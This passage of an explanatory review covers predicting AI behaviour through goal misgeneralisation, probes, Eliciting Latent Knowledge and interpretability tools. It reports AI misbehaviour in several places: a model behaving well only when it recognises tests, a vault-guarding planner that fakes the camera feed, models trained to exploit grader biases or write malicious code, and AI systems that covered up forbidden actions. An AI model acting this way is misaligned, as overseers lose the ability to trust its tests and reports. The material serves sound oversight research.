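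More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of a level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

The amount of variety needed differs between tasks, however. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a virtual mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes and the reward for each maze runs from 0 to 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible score may still produce that mouse. In the experiments, ordinary training produced corner-seeking mice until the cheese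 was elsewhere in about 10% of mazes. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, placing it elsewhere in 1% of mazes was enough.

They propose training more on mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. A mouse that ignores the cheese does worst where the cheese has moved, so it gets more practice there. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. Practical versions could usually handle exceptions that were rarer in training than ordinary training could handle, but one did worse than ordinary training on a more complex task because it misjudged the best possible result. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual mazes, which developers may not have thought about.

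### Forecasting a goal from training

Overseers could tolerate some misgeneralisation if they could forecast which goal a system would learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with 108 agents that learned to reach a coloured shape in a maze. Some trained on one object, and others on two in succession. The researchers then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

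Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the chance of an agent choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. For example, if an agent prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the rest, although nothing in training had required the agents to be this consistent.

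The agents' preferences also depended on the order of training. Agents continued to value features of their first object after training on a second object that lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second object's other feature. Brown and Young built a simple model of how an agent's goals change during training, using a few numbers to represent the goals. It predicted the agents' preferences well, even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to.

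This is promising for overseers because it requires a training history but no access to the network's internals. However, the agents and mazes were very simple, and the details may not transfer. Brown and Young's agents generalised more by shape than by colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and found that it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

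*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test of language models' goals. Suppose researchers train a model to believe that its grader prefers one style of code, and the model starts using that style. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user would like the same style. To find out which, the researchers teach the model that the grader and the user want different things, then check whose preference it follows. In the same way, the warehouse overseer could tell her two robots apart by setting p to 0.3.

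### Reading a plan inside a Sokoban agent

A plan already combines beliefs with a goal, so an overseer who can read the plan may not need to know the beliefs or the goal separately. At p = 0.3, the two robots have the same beliefs but different plans.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gives the most detailed account of a plan inside a network not designed to plan. The agent plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The researchers guessed that it plans using two concepts for each square. One is whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction. The other is whether it will push a box off the square and, if so, which way.

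They trained linear probes to read these concepts from the 32 numbers that each layer of the network holds for a square. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the results usually formed connected paths for the agent and routes from boxes to targets, although some had gaps.

The arrows also showed how the network built its plan. It extended routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. Sometimes it planned a short route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one, or reassigned a box to another target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the plans predicted the agent's later actions more accurately.

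To test whether the agent followed these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's activity to mark squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the appropriate direction. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits and after random edits of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
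|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The Sokoban edits changed what the agent planned to do over many steps, whereas the Othello edits changed a network's record of the present board. The Sokoban agent usually followed the changed plan. To find the plan, researchers still had to guess well which concepts to look for, which is easier in Sokoban's grid than it would be for an office assistant.

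### Plans compared with simulations

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) used four Sokoban agents to compare reading an agent's plan with running a copy of the agent in a learned world model. Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, planned explicitly. The third was of the same type as the one just described, and the fourth showed no sign of planning. For each agent, they trained a separate network to predict its next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

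For MuZero, the predictor was right 40% of the time when given only the board and the current action, and 87% of the time when also given the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most. The internal activity of the other two agents improved predictions only moderately, but simulating those two agents in an accurate world model gave better predictions than using the explicit planners' plans.

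The order changed when the researchers made the world models worse by shrinking them, blocking a quarter of the agent's moves at random or blurring its position. Predictions from plans generally lost less accuracy than predictions from simulations. An agent can make and follow a plan based on a poor world model, as the warehouse robot does when its rollout is missing a barrier. A simulated agent in a poor world model may encounter states it has never seen and behave differently from the real agent.

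Plans had no such advantage in predicting events. The researchers colored a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. With poor world models, sometimes plans gave better predictions and sometimes simulations did. The blue square had no effect on reward, and it disappeared in the smallest world model. If a worker were standing on the blue square, an overseer who knew the robot's plan would still need a good world model of her own to foresee a collision.

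Chung and colleagues read plans in some agents and simulated others, so differences between the agents may explain part of the result. Both methods also require more than reading a world model. The simulation includes a copy of the agent's policy, and without that copy an overseer would know what each action leads to but not which one the agent will take.

Language models may represent plans too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, which Okcu and colleagues also tested, in fully visible grids. Probes of the model's internal activity recovered a rough map and plans of several steps, and its actions were broadly consistent with both. After the model reasoned, its activity contained less about the layout and later steps and more about the next action.

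The model's goal was less clear than its instructions suggested. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. An overseer who had a perfect map and knew the stated goal would not have expected the key to affect the model's moves.

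### One belief, sixteen answers

Beliefs are a better guide when the overseer knows the goal. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one inferred number could predict a language model's answers to many questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Patient records, where the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
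- Transcripts of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, where it was whether a certain player was a werewolf.
- Descriptions of social-science experiments, where it was which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case. In three, it had to estimate how likely the fact was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". In the other 13, it had to make a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts specified the stakes as a minimum probability for acting, the terms of a bet or how much worse one kind of error was than another. For example, a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 20%. The same threshold applies if missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one.

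Smolin and Wilder assumed that all 16 answers depend on one degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. To predict decisions in unfamiliar settings, they used the formula

logit P(yes) = α + β(logit z − logit τ).

Here logit x means log(x/(1 − x)), τ is the threshold implied by the prompt, α is a general leaning towards yes or no, and β measures how sharply decisions follow belief. A model with α = 0, a belief of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.2 outputs yes 94% of the time if β is 5, but only 63% if β is 1.

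The researchers inferred z from some of a model's answers about a case and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number barely changed the accuracy, so a single degree of belief seems to have been enough.

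They then tested the formula on decisions from a framing, a domain or both that they had left out when fitting it. For the most capable models, the predictions still separated yes from no almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than before. For a capable model, an overseer could therefore fit the formula to patients and Werewolf games, then use it to predict decisions about experiments, provided she had some of the model's other answers about each experiment.

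Weaker models were also sensitive to wording. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction, so an overseer who assumed they followed the threshold in the prompt would have mispredicted them. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model.

These results are good evidence that beliefs help to predict behaviour when a model's answers are coherent, but they are little evidence of how the model stores its knowledge. Smolin and Wilder leave open what inside a model corresponds to z. A simulator, a set of rules or a large collection of heuristics could all pass their test if the answers were coherent enough, so coherence may matter more for this kind of prediction than the form of the world model.

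The test also removed much of the difficulty that the two warehouse robots pose, because most of the prompts told the model what threshold to use. Each prompt asked for one answer about one yes-or-no fact, and nobody has shown that the method works for an agent that chooses its own intermediate goals over a long task.

Even in these short tasks, a model's belief changed as it reasoned. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between its lines of reasoning. An answer generally predicted a decision better when both followed the same reasoning. An overseer who questions a fresh copy of a model may therefore misjudge the copy that is about to act.

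### Errors over long reasoning

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a less encouraging conclusion in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They had models attempt the same tasks many times and split the errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes. They measure incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance.

Suppose a robot should take the long route and does so with probability q. If the long route counts as 1 and the short one as 0, its average squared error is 1 − q. Bias contributes (1 − q)² and variance contributes q(1 − q), so the robot's incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, is q. A robot that wrongly takes the short route on 90% of trips has an incoherence of 10%, while one that does so on 10% of trips has an incoherence of 90%. Both are equally easy to predict, because an overseer who always bets on the robot's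 usual choice will be right 90% of the time.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Task difficulty explains only part of this, because longer attempts at the same task were more incoherent than shorter ones, though they succeeded about as often.

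Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as incoherent, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file or driving into a barrier.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long, complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, knowing a system's goal will help overseers less in predicting those failures. The CoinRun agent failed more predictably, since anyone who knew it had learned to move right could have foreseen what it would do.

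The two studies are compatible. Smolin and Wilder measured how well a belief predicts all of a model's answers, right or wrong, while Hägele and colleagues measured what kind of errors remain. A model can become more predictable overall while its few remaining errors become more random. Some of that randomness may come from beliefs that drift as the model reasons. Hägele and colleagues would count this drift as variance between attempts, but an overseer who followed one attempt closely could still predict what the model would do next.

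Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions, and the results from Hägele and colleagues on long reasoning are a good reason to doubt that a belief inferred at the start of a long task would still predict an agent's actions hundreds of steps later. The models Hägele and colleagues tested are now well behind the frontier, so the size of the problem in current agents is unclear. Until someone measures it, an overseer should check the agent's beliefs repeatedly during a long task.

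## Whether overseers can read a system's beliefs

To check an agent's beliefs during a long task, an overseer needs a way to read them. Probes work for facts that researchers have chosen in advance and can label, such as which player holds an Othello square. In an unfamiliar situation, the overseer may not know which beliefs matter, and researchers may not have the true answers they need to train a probe. Alignment researchers disagree about whether an overseer could ever read a system's beliefs reliably in such situations.

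### Why beliefs might share a format

Optimists argue that a capable system benefits from keeping its knowledge in one store with one format, because many parts of the system need its world model. A planner uses it to compare actions, rules of thumb use it to recognise situations, and later plans build on earlier conclusions. If each part stored its information in its own way, the others could not use it. It is also impossible to say in advance which facts a plan will need. Suppose an AI system plays chess with a woman while arguing with her about politics. An angry reply may mean that she is paying less attention to the board, and a system with separate models of chess and argument would miss this. The benefit of a single store grows as the system's tasks affect each other more.

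An overseer who worked out that format could read the whole store without having to find each belief separately. Optimists expect a system's goals and heuristics to be less uniform internally, because other parts of the system use only their outputs, so they recommend starting with the world model.

A common format would be little use if overseers didn't recognise the concepts in it. The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed mainly by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect that they would. An abstraction here is a summary of a thing that keeps only the information relevant to other things. Whether the warehouse barrier is down affects the length of the trip, the queue behind the robot and when the box reaches the lorry, but the scratches on the barrier affect none of these. Any system that predicts such effects efficiently should learn whether the barrier is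 down and ignore the scratches, as people do. If the hypothesis is right, the world largely determines which summaries are efficient, so AI systems and people should end up with many of the same concepts.

The boldest version of the argument is that reading the world model would be enough to make AI safe, even if goals and plans stayed hidden. Critics object that two systems with the same concepts and different purposes behave differently, as the two warehouse robots did at p = 0.3. Optimists reply that engineers would not rely on the original system's goals, but would find a concept they care about in a trained world model and build a new agent that pursues it. That may answer the objection about building safe agents, but it doesn't help an overseer predict an existing agent.

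Optimists themselves cite some evidence from language models that counts against their view. Researchers used an editing method called ROME to change a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The model then placed the tower in Rome when prompted about the tower, but did not mention the tower when prompted about Rome. Similarly, edits to facts about cheese did not carry over to particular cheeses. If the model had kept everything about Rome in one place, the change should have worked in both directions. The edit may have changed only one of several ways the model retrieves the fact, and optimists still expect more capable systems to need a unified store. But an overseer who read "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in one of the models tested could not have safely predicted what that model would write about Rome.

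Critics also doubt that the world's structure determines a single set of concepts. For example, people can usefully be grouped by profession or by nationality, but nobody can work out one grouping from the other. A system might hold several rough copies of a human concept and give them different weights, and its training could affect which concepts it lacks. Even a strong form of the hypothesis implies only that people and AI systems share many concepts, so an overseer could still find some she doesn't understand.

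### The diamond in the vault

Even if a system represents a fact in terms that people could understand, training another network to report it may fail. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) explains one reason, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond.

1. The diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and motors, which are too complicated for people to operate themselves. An AI system operates them, and people watch through a camera.

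2. The system contains a predictor and a planner. The predictor takes the observations so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The planner searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

3. The planner finds a sequence that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera, with a picture of the diamond on it. The predicted video looks perfect. To predict it, though, the predictor probably had to represent the thief and the screen.

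4. To get at that information, people train a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where they are confident of the answer.

5. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer. The two agree wherever people judge correctly. Once the screen is in place, the translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

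Mistakes in the training answers make this problem worse. If people label 10,000 cases and get 1% of them wrong, training will favour a perfect human simulator over a perfect translator, because the simulator reproduces the mistakes while the translator disagrees with those 100 labels.

Better labels help only up to a point. If people use AI tools to examine each case more carefully, a reporter can learn to imitate people with those tools, and it will still mislead them about anything the tools miss. Developers could also penalise complicated reporters, but this favours translation only if translation is simpler than imitating a person. It may not be, especially if the predictor's concepts are far from human ones.

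Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case. They repeatedly proposed a method, then looked for a conceivable reporter that would pass the training and still mislead people. They found no method that they thought would survive every such counterexample. This is a good reason not to treat a reporter's record on checkable questions as proof that it is honest about the rest. But the lack of a worst-case method is not evidence that training usually produces human simulators, which is a question for experiments.

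### When the system has no such concept

Translation is even harder if the system has no concept that corresponds to the question, a problem called ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that models the vault in terms of particles or undiscovered physics. It would have no variable for "diamond", so a translator would need to work out which arrangements of its variables count as a diamond.

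A mismatch can arise in much simpler systems. Suppose the warehouse robot stores one number for the short corridor, the total delay it expects from barriers, queues and wet floors. In training, only a lowered barrier caused a delay of 8 steps, so a probe could detect the barrier perfectly by checking whether the number is 8. If several broken-down robots later cause the same delay there, the probe will indicate a barrier that isn't there.

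The short corridor takes 4 steps plus the delay and the long one takes 8, so the overseer can still predict that the robot will go the long way whenever the expected delay is above 4, whatever the cause. But she can't tell from the expected delay whether to send someone to raise the barrier or to tow away the broken robots. A system can therefore be highly predictable even when a person can't learn what she wants to know from its state.

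### What each kind of model changes

An overseer needs a decoder to read the states of a learned simulator, and in the vault an image decoder produces exactly the video that the thief has faked. But she can also run the simulator with different actions. She could simulate a robot arm reaching for the diamond, or a second camera behind the screen, and decode what happens. If the predictor represents the theft, the arm should close on nothing. This test requires no reporter, but it does require a model that can predict the arm or the second camera accurately. The optimists' argument about formats gives less reason to expect readable simulations than readable concepts, because a simulation may draw on the system's reactions as well as its stored facts.

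If the world model has separate parts, she might find a variable called "diamond_present" and read its value. But the name can mislead her, as "corridor_closed" could. If the variable depends only on the camera, it will stay true when the screen goes up. If a neural network interprets the camera's images for the program, she also has the same translation problem as before.

A collection of associations may contain no single belief about a given fact. Suppose one set of learned rules chooses the robot's route and another sounds its horn when the corridor is closed. When the bulb is dead and the barrier is visible, the first set chooses the short corridor, while the second sounds the horn. A reporter asked whether the robot believes the corridor is closed would still output yes or no. An overseer who relied on "yes" would mispredict the route, and one who relied on "no" would mispredict the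 horn. Smolin and Wilder's work suggests that capable language models are often more coherent than this, at least when a question concerns one fact.

### Probes for truth

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. Researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false, record its internal activity on each, and train a linear probe to separate the two groups. They then use the probe on statements they cannot check. If the probe has found a signal for truth, it might reveal that a model has written something the model represents as false.

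A probe might also have found a signal for something other than the system's beliefs. Suppose popular opinion is right about 980 of 1,000 training statements. A probe that tracks popular opinion will be 98% accurate on them, but it will be wrong whenever popular opinion is wrong. Researchers can add more statements on which popular opinion is wrong, if they know which ones those are. In the worst case, the probe tracks what the people who wrote the labels would believe, and they can't detect this by labeling more statements because the probe will agree with every label.

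A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activity as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Many of those features match recognisable concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team predicted that a probe limited to a few such features would generalise better under distribution shift. The team's paper, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports that this was mostly false. The prediction was about probes in general, so truth probes could be an exception, but it would be unwise to trust one in new situations just because its features have sensible names.

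There is a similar dispute about neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire argued in 2026 that neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, and automatically written descriptions predicted when neurons would respond. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) replied that the result depends on which texts Goodfire used. The critic wants tests on nonsense, on attempts to get round safeguards, and on patterns invented for the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated environment. The critic also wants an explanation to predict the model's behaviour better than someone who has only read the prompt. This demanding standard is the right one for overseers, who can already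 read the prompt.

### Reading words from the middle of a network

Researchers use probes to answer questions they have already thought of. Newer methods produce a description without requiring anyone to choose a question first, which is closer to what an overseer needs in a situation that nobody anticipated.

The oldest of these is the logit lens. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns this list into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the list at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Hugging Face's *J-Space* illustrates the idea by asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To answer, a model has to get from webs to "spider" and then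 to the number of legs, so an overseer might hope to find "spider" in the middle layers.

The logit lens often fails in early layers, which may represent the same concept with different numbers. The Jacobian lens tries to correct for this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to the residual stream in a given layer affects its final values, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts. The average is a matrix J for each layer, and the lens is

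lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh)).

Here h is the list of numbers in that layer, W is the model's scoring matrix, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activity tends to make the model produce, now or later.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. In the final layer, the first raises the score of "table" and the second raises the score of "spider", but in layer 10 the model represents a spider as (3, 0). The logit lens would read this as "table". Suppose also that raising the first number in layer 10 by 1 usually raises the second final number by 0.8 and leaves the first final number unchanged. J then turns (3, 0) into (0, 2.4), and the Jacobian lens gives "spider". J is an average because in a single text the same activity might affect the output in an unusual way.

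When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it wrote only the numbers, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which weren't in the prompt either. On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code and had recognised suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it.

Readouts like these could be coincidences, so the researchers also suppressed the part of the model's activity that the lens can read, which they call the J-space. The model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally. The researchers also examined two models trained to misbehave. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of systems that grade AI answers, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code.

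In another experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. After this training, its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space. Removing those words reversed most of the improvement, which is better evidence than the readouts alone that the model uses what the lens reads.

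The J-space also gives the optimists' argument some support. Many parts of the network read from it and write to it, more than use other internal representations, so it works somewhat like a shared format. Optimists had drawn on the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's theory that the brain makes information available to many processes by placing it in a common workspace. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) finds several close similarities between the J-space and that workspace. But most of the model's representations lie outside the J-space, so even a perfect reading of it would miss most of the processing.

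A list of words also doesn't fully specify a belief. If the lens shows "diamond", "thief" and "screen" while the vault's AI system is planning, the overseer has good reason to investigate, but she can't tell from the list whether the system expects a theft, has ruled one out or is planning to prevent one. The basic lens finds only concepts that fit in one token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

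Outside assessments have been mixed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the two lenses on small, old language models. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger, and more data did not change the result. Models this small may lack whatever structure the lens detects in Claude, but the method can't be assumed to work on every network. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, accepts the main claims and expects the lens to be useful in limited ways, such as suggesting explanations for odd behaviour during an audit.

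One problem is that some positions in a text add mostly noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activity, compute a separate matrix for each group, and learn how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weighting mainly discards groups that give poor readouts. In their preliminary tests, the improved lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

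### Translating activity into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that describes a model's internal activity in sentences, which can state relations that a list of words leaves out. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, receives the target model's activity and describes it in text. Another copy, the reconstructor, predicts the original activity from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

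The score is the share of the variation in the activity that the reconstruction explains:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activity from its mean).

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

Because the target is the model's activity, nobody has to label what the model believes. This avoids the step in the vault example that rewards a reporter for agreeing with people. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The two networks could develop a private code, or pad the text with false details that don't affect the score. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both networks on ordinary summaries and penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that starting point. A score of 0.7 also means that 30% of the variation is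 missing, and a dangerous belief might take up much less than that, as the ball in Pong took up very few pixels.

Descriptions sometimes contain false details. For example, a description might name a king when the text is about a historical dynasty but never mentions him. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. An overseer could therefore learn from such a description that a robot's activity concerns an obstacle, but she should be more cautious about trusting it on which corridor is blocked.

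The researchers edited the descriptions to test whether they capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description of its activity at the end of the first line indicated it planned to end the next with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". But the edits succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

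Researchers have already used the method to find the cause of a real fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They then searched its training data and found prompts that had been translated into English, paired with answers that had not. In five cases where the model switched languages, the descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model wrote in it, so an overseer who read them could have predicted the switch.

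Beliefs about being tested are harder to verify, because nobody has a record of what the model actually believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the descriptions changed in the expected direction. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the method detects such beliefs in general, but it doesn't show much about whether any single description is right.

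A different approach, from the research organisation Transluce, makes predicting behaviour the goal of training. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to compress a model's activity into a short list of concepts, and a decoder to answer questions about the model's behaviour from that list alone. If the list leaves out something that affects the behaviour, the decoder's predictions should be less accurate. An overseer gets both a readable list and a prediction. The training still needs questions with known answers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that methods of this kind must generalise from the narrow range of cases where researchers have such answers.

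### Why the laboratories changed their aims

These tools leave most of a network unexplained, and the two laboratories with the best-known interpretability teams have largely accepted this. Google DeepMind's team changed direction first. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks almost completely to working directly on safety problems, and it now measures progress on tasks with clear results. Neel Nanda, who works on that team and found that OthelloGPT represents the board linearly, told interviewer Robert Wiblin that he doesn't see a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

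The team's leading example comes from Anthropic, whose existing tests showed that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers found a direction in its activity that represented being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They learned that the test results were a poor forecast by finding and changing one belief, without needing a full account of the network.

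Some researchers regret the change. One critic replied to the DeepMind post that major discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use, and that the field may be giving up on a real science of intelligence. A complete explanation would be more useful than a list of readouts for predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The critic's argument is a reason for some people to keep looking for one, but overseers who have to make decisions now can't wait for it.

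Lindsey (December 2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had mainly tried to explain networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how those interact. The team found it difficult to give a complete account, but translating activity into text was tractable. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

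Lindsey also gives practical reasons for reading a model's internal states. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted. Overseers have so far relied heavily on the reasoning that models write down, but that reasoning is becoming less informative, which makes internal readings more important. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

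Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on tools that translate activity into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That role is demanding, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it will miss 10 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be correct.

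Such a monitor can be useful if people or other tools check what it flags, but relying on it alone to determine what to block would be unsafe. The real error rates may be higher or lower than these, and they could change in situations unlike those used to test the monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are "poorly understood".

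## What cognitive science says about mental models and predicting others

A monitor's output helps overseers only if they can work out from it what the system will do next. A system's predictability therefore depends partly on the overseer, and a world model that a computer runs easily may be hard for a person to follow. People might find a system easiest to predict if it predicts events the way they mainly do, whether that is by mental simulation, rules or habits.

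### A physics engine in the head

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) turned Craik's idea of a small-scale model in the head into a program they could compare with people. They proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", which works like the software that moves objects in a video game but allows for uncertainty in perception.

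In the first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated how likely each was to fall. The program evaluated the same towers in four steps.

1. It shifted the blocks by small random amounts, typically a fifth of the length of a block's shorter side, because people can't see exactly where each block is.
2. It added a random push about as strong as a light tap, then simulated gravity, friction and collisions in short time steps.
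3. It recorded the share of blocks that fell.
4. It repeated this with new random shifts and pushes, and averaged the results.

The program's results correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the random shifts and pushes, the correlation was only 0.64. For example, one tower stands up under exact physics but is so delicately balanced that almost any shift brings it down. Both people and the program with random shifts and pushes rated it among the least stable.

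Battaglia and colleagues had tuned the amount of noise to fit these ratings, so the first result is less impressive than it sounds. But they kept the same settings when they asked a new group which way each tower would fall, and the program's answer was within 45 degrees of people's for 89% of the towers. In a harder test, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off. When people didn't know the direction of the bump, the correlation between their judgments and the program's was 0.89, but it dropped to 0.68 if the program ignored obstacles fixed to the table. Formulas based on visible features, such as the height of a tower, predicted people's answers less well in every experiment.

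People's answers agreed with exact physics on only 66% of the towers in the first experiment, and neither practice nor feedback improved their judgements. A robot with a perfect simulator would therefore surprise these people on about a third of the towers, for example by resting a box on one they expected to collapse. This shows that a more accurate simulator can be harder for people to predict. The disagreement should be smaller in most warehouses, because everyday scenes are usually more clear-cut than these towers.

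Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's answers that a person runs roughly three to seven mental simulations to make a judgement. That is enough to tell a steady tower from a shaky one, but too few to reliably notice rare outcomes. If a hazard occurs in one run in twenty, the chance that it appears in none of five runs is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%. An overseer who imagines what a robot will do next will probably miss such a hazard, even if her mental model of the robot is accurate.

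### Reasoning without simulating

Critics think that simulation explains only a small part of physical reasoning. Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, give the example of an eel in a closed fish tank. Anyone can tell that the eel will stay in the tank. To reach that answer by simulation, a person would need to know how eels swim, then imagine many possible movements and check where each one ends. It is much simpler to use the rule that things in a closed container stay there. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, add the example of a lost suitcase that turns up at the wrong airport. If it is still locked, the owner can tell that a shirt they packed is still inside, even though they don't know what happened on the way and so have nothing to simulate.

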